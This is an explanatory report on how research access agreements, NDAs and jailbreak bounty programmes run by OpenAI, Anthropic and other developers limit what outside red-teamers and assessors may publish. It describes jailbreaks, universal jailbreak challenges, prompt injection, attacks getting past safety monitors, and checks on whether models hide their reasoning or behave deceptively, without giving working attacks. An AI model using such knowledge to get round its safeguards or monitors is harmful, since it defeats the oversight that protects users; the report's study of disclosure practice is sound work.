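# Publication rights and developer review in AI research access agreements

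## How research access agreements limit publication

AI developers let outside researchers test their models, in some cases before release, and ask them to accept terms in return. These terms, which this report calls a research access agreement, often determine what a researcher may publish about the flaws she finds. For example, she might find a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests its developer built it to refuse, and want to publish a paper reporting how often it works and on which model. Depending mostly on how she got access to the model, she may be able to post the paper when she likes, at some risk to her account, or she may need the developer's written permission to publish any of it.

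### Routes to access

Anyone can pay for a public OpenAI account. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about the models it sells access to and asks researchers to report safety and security problems to it privately.

Some researchers use the same models at the developer's expense. Anthropic normally gives successful applicants $1,000 of credit for the standard Claude models and no exemption from its usage policy, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). OpenAI offers up to $1,000 on similar conditions, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Attacking a model usually means sending it requests that the usage policy forbids, and the developer may suspend the researcher's account. Anthropic therefore directs people who study jailbreaks to its bounty programme.

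Anthropic and OpenAI run bounty programmes that pay for working attacks, and both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing information it defines as confidential. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a new jailbreak of the most serious type earns up to $35,000. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July.

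Early access lets researchers try a model before its launch. OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for it in *Early access for safety testing* and closed applications in January 2025. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited participants to safety research but added no publication clause to OpenAI's general business terms.

Outside people or organisations (assessors) get the deepest access under contracts to assess unreleased models, meaning models or versions that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving assessors early versions of GPT-5, in some cases without safety mitigations or with a direct view of the model's written reasoning. These assessors sign NDAs, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Anthropic reserves its non-public models for a very small number of such partnerships. *Embedded Assessments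 for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent extension of the arrangement, in which assessors work inside the developer's offices with access much like an employee's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026.

### Why the developer can set terms

A developer can set terms for research access because nobody else has the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a model closed-weight if the developer has not released its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so outsiders cannot copy them. Researchers who download an open-weight model can run it on their own machines for as long as they like, but every request to a closed-weight model goes through a service that the developer controls and can switch off. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that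 OpenAI and Anthropic say holding back the weights helps prevent misuse, while researchers have argued that it hampers independent evaluation and reproducibility.

Developers have even more bargaining power before a model is released, because an assessor who rejects the publication terms cannot get the same model from anyone else. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators without early access can test only the commercial product. Its guardrails may hide what the underlying model can do, its rate limits may keep the sample too small for reliable statistics, and customers already have access to any dangerous capability by then.

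Developers have more reason to want restrictive terms when they grant deeper access. An evaluator who can retrain a model on her own data, or probe the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, learns how to get past its safeguards, and an attacker could use that knowledge if it leaked. The probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its design. An assessor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also mention reputational damage if worrying behaviour becomes public, and they count NDAs among the legal safeguards against leaks. A confidentiality clause can therefore protect users from attackers and the company from embarrassment, and an outsider cannot easily tell from the clause which purpose it served in a given case.

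### Types of clause

The table sets out the main ways in which an agreement can limit publication, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Clause | What the developer can do | What can still reach readers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice right | See the draft before publication and comment on it | Whatever the researcher decides to print |
| Review for confidential information | Have specific confidential material removed (redaction) | The findings, less the redactions |
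| Review for accuracy | Challenge factual claims before publication | The findings, with corrections or a recorded disagreement |
| Embargo | Delay publication for a period | The findings, late |
| Naming restriction | Keep the model's or the developer's name out | A result with no named model or developer |
| Approval right, or veto | Refuse publication | Whatever the developer accepts |
| Total confidentiality | Rely on silence as the default | Nothing, unless the developer gives permission |

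The order is only rough. A two-year embargo can harm a paper more than a veto the developer never uses, most agreements combine several clauses, and much depends on how those clauses are worded.

A notice right lets the developer see a draft before publication but not block it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside four companies, METR sent the participants a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them that this was notice, not a request for approval. METR still made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after reading their comments, so even a notice right gives the developer some influence over the text.

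What a developer can remove when it reviews a draft for confidential information depends on how the agreement defines "confidential". Charnock, Williams and colleagues summarise a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which the developer could redact only material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, and could not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's definition, in the contract excerpts it has published, includes the outputs of its unreleased models. Under a definition that broad, a transcript of an unreleased model giving a forbidden answer is confidential, so reviewing the draft comes close to deciding whether the finding can be published. Some assessors add a redaction summary statement to tell readers whether the redactions removed anything important to the conclusions.

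Accuracy is the least contentious ground for review when the error is a wrong date or a misnamed model version. But a complaint about the accuracy of an attack's success rate can become an argument over method, because the rate depends on how many attempts the researcher allowed and what she counted as a harmful answer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest giving developers a limited time to point out errors, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and the report includes any remaining disagreement. OpenAI checks accuracy as part of its approval, so the company makes the final decision.

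An embargo resembles coordinated disclosure, the practice in software security of reporting a flaw privately to whoever can repair it and publishing after the repair or an agreed deadline. The deadline protects the researcher because she may publish once it passes, even if the developer has not repaired the flaw. A contractual embargo can instead run until an event that the developer controls, such as the model's release, with no fixed deadline.

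Coordinated disclosure also suits AI models less well than it suits software. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, contrasted his AI work with his earlier work as a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. Penetration testers have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. His process for AI flaws was ad hoc, and he could not be sure whom to tell when a flaw affected both a model's developer and every company building on that model. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said in her keynote that AI failures are hard to mitigate because AI systems are probabilistic and the mechanism behind a failure is hard to identify. A developer may make a jailbreak work less often without stopping it entirely, and then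 it is unclear when the flaw counts as repaired. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented coordinated flaw disclosure, an adapted scheme that includes a process for adjudicating disputes.

Naming restrictions vary in scope. METR let the companies in its 2026 assessment anonymise non-public information about themselves, so readers may learn that something happened at one of four developers but not which one. Anthropic's bounty rules go further and forbid participants from disclosing information about the models they test.

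An exit clause can act as an approval right. Charnock, Williams and colleagues discuss one that would let a developer block publication of the findings, provided that the public still learned the purpose and dates of the engagement. METR's pilot gave companies more freedom. A participant could withdraw for any reason, without the public knowing, at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information. None of the four companies had a right to approve the final report, but each could have kept its non-public information out of it by withdrawing before that point.

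Researchers can usually publish by default, but under total confidentiality they may disclose only what the developer has cleared. OpenAI placed all prompts, completions, findings and communications in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) under NDA.

### Ownership and the secrecy of the agreement

Two further limits are easy to overlook, because neither looks like a rule about publishing.

Ownership of the results can also limit publication. In OpenAI's published excerpts, the assessor either keeps the right to use its own work for research and academic publication, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. A licence back implies that the developer owns the work, so the assessor must publish within the terms of the licence, which covers non-commercial uses and includes the approval requirement. Ownership can also give the two sides unequal rights over the same finding. Anthropic may store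 and publish bounty participants' submissions indefinitely, but participants need its consent to disclose a jailbreak even after Anthropic has resolved it.

Confidentiality of the agreement itself can also limit publication. OpenAI treats the terms of its assessment contracts as confidential, so an assessor may need the company's permission to explain why a report is late or a section is missing. OpenAI voluntarily published excerpts from these contracts in November 2025 but called them illustrative, and outsiders do not know how many of its agreements contain the same wording.

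Assessors also keep information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and telling only the researchers directly involved who the developer is. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something reveals information. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that several competing developers trust with their secrets, but they also mean that when no report on a model appears, readers cannot tell whether nobody tested it, the tests found nothing worth reporting, or the developer stopped publication. As a partial remedy, Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that a detailed report could summarise the key terms of the engagement and any constraints on what the evaluators could report.

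### Which attack results go missing

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has several attack results that could be published separately: the technique itself, in enough detail for someone else to use it; the fact that it exists; its success rate; the model and version it worked on; the safeguards it got past; and the time and skill it took. Failures are also attack results, such as a month of expert effort that never got through. These results differ a good deal in risk. An NDA that covers all findings treats a working prompt and a success rate alike, although the prompt helps an attacker directly and the success rate mainly helps people judge how safe the model is.

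A jailbreak's scope matters as much as its success rate. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which depend on the details of one question or context, from universal jailbreaks, which use a single technique to get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. OpenAI's bounty tests for universal jailbreaks by requiring one prompt to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. A universal jailbreak suggests that the safeguard as a whole has failed, while a narrow one may expose a gap around one topic, so leaving a universal jailbreak out of the literature would mislead readers more.

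When a developer decides which findings are published, the public record can mislead even if every report in it is accurate. Suppose ten teams test a model and five break it. If the developer approves all five reports from the teams that failed but only one from the teams that succeeded, readers see one break in six tests instead of five in ten. Long embargoes can also distort the record, because the published results on a model may appear only after many people have stopped using it. Customers choosing a model, regulators, and other developers whose safeguards may share the weakness all rely on public information. They can't correct for the missing reports without knowing which clauses applied and how often developers used them.

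There are three broad positions on who should decide what is published. The first is developer approval, which OpenAI practises: the company that supplied the access reads each publication and may refuse it. Those who favour the second, publication without consent, would have researchers warn the developer privately where users are at risk, and then publish on their own judgement. The third is limited review, which METR used in its 2026 assessment and Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend. The developer may redact certain information, but the assessor keeps control of the text, and readers learn whether the redactions affected the conclusions. METR let each company redact any non-public information about itself, while Charnock, Williams and colleagues would allow only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information.

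## What assessors of unreleased models may publish

The appendix to OpenAI's November 2025 post on external testing contains three excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The publication clause lets assessors publish their work under certain conditions. The confidentiality clause defines what they must keep secret, and the exceptions clause lists information they need not keep secret. The excerpts are illustrative and OpenAI has not published the full contracts, so a particular assessor may have signed stricter or looser terms.

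The excerpts probably come from at least two contracts. In the publication and confidentiality clauses, the assessor is a "Supplier" who performs services for OpenAI, while the exceptions clause uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". The exceptions clause is the most generous of the three, but outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to an assessor who signed the publication clause.

### The conditions on publishing

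Under the publication clause, the assessor may use her work for research, education and academic publication if she meets three conditions.

An assessor's use of the work must be non-commercial. A university group that posts a free paper clearly meets this condition. It is less clear whether a company that sells safety testing does, because a public report on a well-known model also advertises the company, and the excerpt does not define "commercial". OpenAI has let such firms publish. It cites a GPT-5 assessment by Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, among the reports that came out after its review.

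The publication must also leave out OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has permitted the disclosure in writing beforehand.

Finally, the assessor must submit the work to OpenAI and get its written approval before any "publication or disclosure". Disclosure is broader than publication, so on this wording she needs approval even to give a conference talk or to warn another developer whose model may have the same weakness. She can't treat silence as consent, because the approval has to be in writing.

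The approval condition applies even to a draft with no confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't list grounds for refusal, set a deadline for a reply or provide for an appeal. If OpenAI refused a draft because it was embarrassing, the assessor could cite the company's blog post but nothing in the excerpt. But OpenAI left out the opening of the clause, so the full contract may contain limits that outsiders can't see.

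### What counts as confidential

The excerpts contain two overlapping definitions of confidential information. The one in the publication clause covers OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the assessor created or discovered by using them, including a success rate.

The confidentiality clause is broader. It covers the terms of the agreement, what the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, technology and research during the job, and all of her work product, whichever model it concerns. On its face, this makes even an attack success rate that she measured on a model already in public use confidential. She may use confidential information only for her services to OpenAI. The excerpt does not define "work product", but if the term includes the tests she wrote for the job, she could not reuse them on another company's model without permission.

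When a contract contains both clauses, the natural reading is that OpenAI's written approval releases the work from confidentiality. Without that approval, the confidentiality clause exempts only information that is public through no fault of the assessor, that she can show she already had, or that she lawfully received from someone else.

These exceptions only partly help with attack results. If an unconnected researcher posts a jailbreak that an assessor has just found, the assessor may discuss the technique because it is public, but her measurements of how well it works on an unreleased model are still confidential. An assessor keeps her right to a jailbreak if she can prove that she had it before the job, so she has good reason to keep a dated record of her methods.

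The exceptions clause also covers independent development, so the duty of secrecy does not apply if colleagues who never saw OpenAI's information find the same flaw. The clause also permits disclosures required by law or court order, provided that the assessor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A regulator with legal powers could therefore obtain a finding, but this exception would not cover an assessor who volunteered one.

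### When a model counts as released

Under the publication clause, a model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the assessor proposes to publish, regardless of when the test took place. A result that is confidential in October can stop being confidential under this definition in November if the model has launched by then, although the assessor still needs approval to publish it.

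The clause therefore works like an embargo with no fixed end date. If OpenAI cancels the model, the results stay confidential indefinitely, even if it did so because an assessor found something dangerous.

The test also applies to each version and snapshot separately. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a copy of a model saved during development, and assessors often work on several. During its two-week evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the later checkpoint was final, and the next day that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Under the publication clause, results from a discarded checkpoint stay confidential after the launch unless OpenAI approves their publication, even though most readers would regard them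 as results about the same model. METR's report, which OpenAI approved, includes some results from the early checkpoint and two short extracts from the model's written reasoning.

A developer may also offer a model only to selected customers. The publication clause refers to release "to the general public", and the exceptions clause refers to a version that OpenAI has made generally available, but neither excerpt specifies how many people must have access before a model counts as released.

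### The two-year limit

Under the exceptions clause, the duty of secrecy ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets.

Two years is a long time to delay publishing a finding about an AI model. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI described outside testing of its o3 model. A year later, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI described the testing of GPT-5.5. An attack result published after two years could still help researchers who study how safeguards have changed.

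The trade-secret exception could keep some findings confidential for longer. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes steps to protect. The design of a safety filter could easily qualify. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because OpenAI could argue that a working attack reveals how its safeguards are built, and the assessor could answer that a flaw gives the company no commercial advantage. The excerpt doesn't define the term or specify who decides what qualifies, so an assessor who publishes after two years takes a legal risk.

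The start of the two-year secrecy period is also unclear. If OpenAI hands over a document, the two years run from that day. But if the assessor discovers a flaw herself, nobody has disclosed it to her, and the excerpt gives no other starting date. After the two years, only the duty of secrecy ends. If her contract also contains the approval condition, she may still need written approval, because the excerpt sets no time limit on that condition.

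### The same finding on three versions

Suppose an assessor attacks a model and counts how many of 100 dangerous questions it answers correctly. A pre-release checkpoint that OpenAI later changes answers 60, and the released model answers 30. A version with its safeguards removed, which OpenAI never releases, answers 80 without being attacked, because OpenAI trained it to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI calls such a model "helpful-only".

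| Result | Publication clause | Confidentiality clause | Exceptions clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, on the checkpoint | Confidential even after launch; she needs written permission and approval | Confidential as her work product | She may publish with written approval, or after two years unless it is a trade secret |
| 30, on the released model | No longer confidential because of release status; she still needs written approval | Confidential as her work product | She may publish in non-commercial research without approval |
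| 80, without safeguards | Confidential indefinitely; she needs written permission and approval | Confidential as her work product | She may publish with written approval, or after two years unless it is a trade secret |

If OpenAI released the exact checkpoint she tested, her result of 60 would fall under the same rules as the result on the released model.

The excerpts differ most on whether an assessor needs approval to publish results from a released model. The publication clause requires approval for any publication of the assessor's work under the contract, while the exceptions clause lets her publish results from a generally available version without approval. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute are closer to the exceptions clause. OpenAI said that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the deployed model independently, but that results from the pre-release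 period are under NDA and need approval.

An assessor who is refused permission to publish by OpenAI could therefore wait for the launch, repeat the test through public access and publish the new figure. This protects an important part of her freedom, but she may still be unable to report the whole finding, because the attack may work less well on the released model, or not at all. In that case users are safer, but the public never learns that the weakness existed or that outside testing led to its repair.

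She would also lose the comparison between versions. The 30 alone shows that the attack still works. Comparing it with the 80 shows that the safeguards stop more than half of the dangerous answers even under attack, which is more useful to somebody deciding whether the model is safe enough. To publish that comparison, she would have to include a result from a model that the public will never have.

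The same problem arises when an assessor sees how the safeguards work. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, prototype safeguards for GPT-5.5, the design of its monitoring system and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that this access made stress testing more rigorous and vulnerabilities easier to find. Under contracts like those excerpted, an explanation of why an attack got past the monitor would rely on confidential information, even if anyone could reproduce the attack.

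### How OpenAI has used its approval right

METR assessed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and has described OpenAI's review in both cases. It examined whether continued development of such models could let AI systems greatly speed up AI research or operate and copy themselves independently of people. It judged both risks low.

METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report opens with a note on independence. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the report. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential material and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes that it considered problematic. It could also freely publish anything that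 depended only on access that had since become public.

In the same footnote, METR warned readers not to take the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR still supported the pilot as a way to work out how third-party evaluation should operate before adding formal oversight.

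For GPT-5, a METR employee has listed what the published report left out. Lucas Sato, commenting on the forum LessWrong, named three redactions:

- details and exact wording of the "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025

The checklist lists questions for the developer about matters METR can't establish by testing, such as whether training taught the model to hide its reasoning. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

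The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report shows more clearly what readers lose. METR summarised OpenAI's answers to the checklist in a table, noting that it had received more detail than the table shows and had not verified the statements. Most entries are informative, such as OpenAI's statement that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. But in one entry, METR reported only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about METR's assumptions.

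Those assumptions support METR's forecast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. From past trends, it projected a worst case of about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and it adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. The projection allowed for OpenAI using equally capable models internally 60 days before release. METR chose the 60-day figure itself, and confidential information from OpenAI later let it judge this with more confidence. Readers can follow the projection, but they have to take METR's word that the confidential information supports the limit.

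I find METR's limited account credible because METR saw the text before and after review and volunteered the warning about OpenAI's legal rights.

 

Both reports were reassuring, though, so OpenAI had little reason to resist them. They do not show how it would handle a report that its safeguards had failed. Communications staff were also involved in the review, which leaves some doubt about its purpose. Their job includes protecting the company's image, but they may only have been coordinating publication with the launch.

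OpenAI also publishes assessors' findings in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. It told the Future of Life Institute that it includes excerpts which it and the assessor have agreed on or written, and that it has the final say on what goes in. When it writes its own summary of an assessor's findings, it asks the assessor to check the facts before release.

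### Early access without a publication clause

OpenAI's early-access programme for safety researchers had much shorter terms. The *Early Access Terms* of December 2024 covered forthcoming models, including o3-mini, and forbade participants to share their access, train other models on the outputs or try to extract OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could review participants' prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms, and could withdraw features without notice. Participants did not have to give feedback, but OpenAI could use any feedback without restriction.

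The page has no publication clause, no requirement to submit drafts, and no claim to own the findings. In its invitation, OpenAI encouraged researchers to build new evaluations and controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and hoped that their insights would contribute to safety research more broadly. The researchers would probably have to publish to make that contribution.

The lack of a publication clause does not give participants permission to publish. The early-access page makes access subject to OpenAI's Business Terms and treats the model as a beta service under its Service Terms, so any general duty of confidentiality in those documents would apply to participants. A researcher who wanted to publish before the launch would have to check both. The page does show that OpenAI could offer pre-release access without including a right to approve publications in the programme's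 own terms. However, OpenAI offered this access alongside its formal third-party testing, and the page does not promise participants the models without safeguards or the confidential information that some assessors receive.

### What other developers have disclosed

Most of what is known about other developers' terms comes from their multiple-choice answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. Few companies answered at first. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records responses in July 2025 from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, but none from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. xAI said at the time that it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

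More companies took part in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. The table compares their answers with those in the July 2026 edition.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testers may publish their own tests of the deployed model; pre-release results need approval | The same, and some findings remain internal |
| Anthropic | Testers may publish after company review or possible redaction; Anthropic also summarises findings | The same |
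| Google DeepMind | The company publishes its own summary | The same |
| xAI | Testers may publish after company review or possible redaction | No survey response; terms not specified in the system card |
| Meta | No survey response | Took part in the survey, but its testers' publication rights are not specified |

Anthropic answered that an assessor may publish after "company review/possible redaction". This survey option covers both a company that can only remove a few secrets and one that can refuse the whole report. OpenAI chose the same option, and its contract excerpt contains an approval right. Anthropic's ordinary assessment contracts may give it a narrower right than OpenAI's, but its survey answer is not evidence of that. The same is true of xAI's answer from December 2025.

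Judging by its answer, Google DeepMind appears to give testers the least independence. It publishes high-level summaries of their findings in its model cards and technical reports, and has the final say over the content. It chose none of the options under which testers publish for themselves. This does not prove that its contracts forbid them to, because the question was about which arrangements had applied to the testers' findings. In December 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to give more detail about its external testing programme, but its July 2026 answer on publication was unchanged.

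Meta named several outside testers of its Muse Spark model, including Apollo Research, which looked for deceptive behaviour. The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta summarised Apollo's findings in its system card, but the institute found no statement of what Apollo itself could publish. It found no description of outside pre-release testing in xAI's system card for Grok 4.1.

Another option in the survey was to commit in advance to reproducing an independent report in the model card without redactions. No company chose it in December 2025 or July 2026. Zhipu AI had chosen it in July 2025, along with three other arrangements, when it said it intended to share its model with outside organisations. By July 2026 the company, now called Z.ai, reported that it had commissioned no external testing before release.

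### Agreements with government institutes

The UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test unreleased models. Both examined GPT-5.5 before its release, and the UK institute tested checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for cyber capabilities and signs of misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI's contract excerpts may not apply to the two government institutes. Its November 2025 post lists its work with them separately from the third-party assessments whose terms it describes, and the excerpts refer to a "Supplier", which fits a paid contractor better than a government body. Neither the post nor the *AI Safety Index* gives the publication terms of the government agreements.

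OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to make their full findings public, and gave some forms of testing by the two government institutes as an example. It also named the UK AISI among the evaluators that had published work independently. If an institute publishes no report, that may be its own choice, for instance because the findings bear on national security, so the absence of a report is weak evidence by itself about the developer's terms. This is OpenAI's account of the institutes' preferences, and an institute that had agreed to confidentiality might describe the choice differently.

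According to the Future of Life Institute, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers deploying a new frontier model to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can meet that requirement without revealing what the evaluators were allowed to publish.

According to the Institute's summary, SB 315 goes further for annual audits, which would begin in 2028. Within 30 days of receiving an auditor's report, the developer would have to post a high-level summary and a copy of the full report, which it could redact. The audits would examine whether the developer had complied with its own safety framework, so they would reveal a jailbreak only if it was relevant to compliance.

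## What jailbreak bounties and ordinary accounts allow researchers to publish

Researchers can attack a commercially available model without an assessment contract. They can join a bounty programme, which gives them permission and may pay them, or use an ordinary account and risk losing it. This choice largely determines what they can publish, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties require an NDA and ordinary accounts do not.

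### Anthropic's biology bounty

Anthropic runs its Model Safety Bug Bounty through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to Anthropic's latest model with its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new, universal jailbreak. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which Anthropic alone judges.

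Without permission, a participant may tell the public only that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected her for it. She needs express permission to disclose a jailbreak, the test questions, details of the classifiers and other safeguards, information about the models, the names of other participants, or any other information related to the programme. That last category includes results that would be of little use to an attacker, such as a participant's failure to break the model after two months of trying.

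Anthropic's help page for the programme gives no date after which participants may publish, even once the company has fixed the jailbreak, and no grounds for refusing permission. Anthropic could reasonably worry that somebody would adapt a blocked technique to get past the new classifier, or use it on another company's model. That worry hardly applies to a one-line statement that a universal jailbreak existed and took Anthropic three weeks to fix, but participants need permission to publish that too.

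The ban on disclosing information about the models is harder to explain for a model that the public already uses. It made more sense in earlier bounties, where participants learned about future products. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet deployed, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes another bounty on unreleased classifiers. The current programme mainly tests safeguards already in use, although Anthropic occasionally adds classifiers that it hopes to launch.

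Anthropic may use and publish submissions for safety research, model development and related purposes, and it owes participants nothing further. It could therefore describe a participant's jailbreak in a paper while the participant still needed consent to discuss it. Unlike the excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with assessors, the help page has no exception for information that has become public, though the NDA itself may contain one.

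Anthropic could use these rights to publish totals that reveal no technique. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives such figures for a separate contest, in which participants tried to get past Anthropic's defences on eight levels. The contest had 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The bounty's help page does not commit Anthropic to publishing similar figures for the bounty.

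### Anthropic's rules for ordinary security flaws

Anthropic gives researchers more freedom to disclose technical flaws in its websites and applications than jailbreaks found through its bounty. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers the technical flaws, the company fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. It encourages them to report a flaw to every AI company affected and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other services. The jailbreak bounty's help page contains no such promise. As that page is worded, a participant whose jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model would need Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor.

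However, one of the policy's conditions is hard to reconcile with a right to disclose. Anthropic presumes good faith if a researcher agrees, among other things, not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until the company gives her written notice. Anthropic promises to acknowledge her report within three business days and to support "timely and safe disclosure", but it sets no deadline for sending the notice. It probably means to control only the timing, but the wording would allow it to delay publication indefinitely by not sending the notice.

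Anthropic repeated both statements in the rules of its public security bounty on HackerOne in May 2026, so the tension between them is unlikely to be a drafting mistake. A researcher who publishes early would lose the presumption of good faith and perhaps the policy's safe harbour, Anthropic's promise not to take legal action over her research. Those consequences are milder than for a participant in the jailbreak bounty, who would be breaking a signed NDA.

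Neither the disclosure policy nor the security bounty covers jailbreaks. The policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, as well as problems in the content of prompts and responses. Anthropic asks researchers to email jailbreaks to its safety staff in enough detail to reproduce them. Jailbreak researchers therefore can't rely on the policy's support for disclosure or its safe harbour.

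A researcher can report a universal jailbreak without joining the bounty. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to an open form for jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats, and mentions neither an NDA nor a reward. Reporting this way appears to leave her free to publish, but it doesn't authorize the testing that produced the jailbreak.

Anthropic applies firmer deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), for reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days, down from 90, and all others after 45 days. If a software maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. Anthropic says AI models make it increasingly likely that somebody else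 will find the same flaw, so a report no longer stays private for months.

That reasoning applies equally to ordinary flaws in Anthropic's own products, for which it gives outside researchers no deadline. Jailbreaks are harder to repair completely, but Anthropic already allows for slow repairs. Help Net Security reports, for instance, that Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor when a flaw can be fixed only by changing an internet standard. It could likewise agree on a longer timeline with the researcher who found a jailbreak.

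### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has announced four biology bounties since July 2025. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), was for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September, and the GPT-5.5 bounty opened in April 2026. OpenAI turned that bounty into an ongoing private programme in July 2026.

| Start | Model | Challenge | Top reward | What the NDA covers |
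|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt that gets answers to ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | Prompts, completions, findings and communications |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app | One prompt for five biological questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | The same |
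| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Not specified in the announcement |

Completions are the model's answers. The NDA also covers findings, including conclusions that quote no prompt or answer, such as an estimate of how long an expert needs to break the safeguards. It covers communications too, so OpenAI's handling of a report stays private. If a participant disagreed with OpenAI's decision that a jailbreak was not universal, she could not publish the exchange. Anthropic at least allows participants to say that they took part, while OpenAI has not said in its announcements whether its participants may.

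OpenAI requires an NDA for the ongoing programme but did not repeat the list of what the NDA covers. It probably covers the same things as before, since OpenAI presented the programme as a continuation of the GPT-5.5 bounty and did not ask earlier applicants to reapply. Because the programme has no closing date, OpenAI no longer has an obvious moment to announce how many people tried and how many succeeded.

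The reward does not compensate everyone for staying silent. In the first three bounties, OpenAI reserved the full $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Anyone who found a different one later had signed the same NDA but could receive only a smaller, discretionary award. The two 2025 bounties also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts, but the 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5 did not.

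### OpenAI's general bounties

OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty in March for other kinds of misuse. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's AI agent will read, so that the agent leaks private data or takes a harmful action. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme and invites people who study them to apply to its private campaigns, such as the biology bounties.

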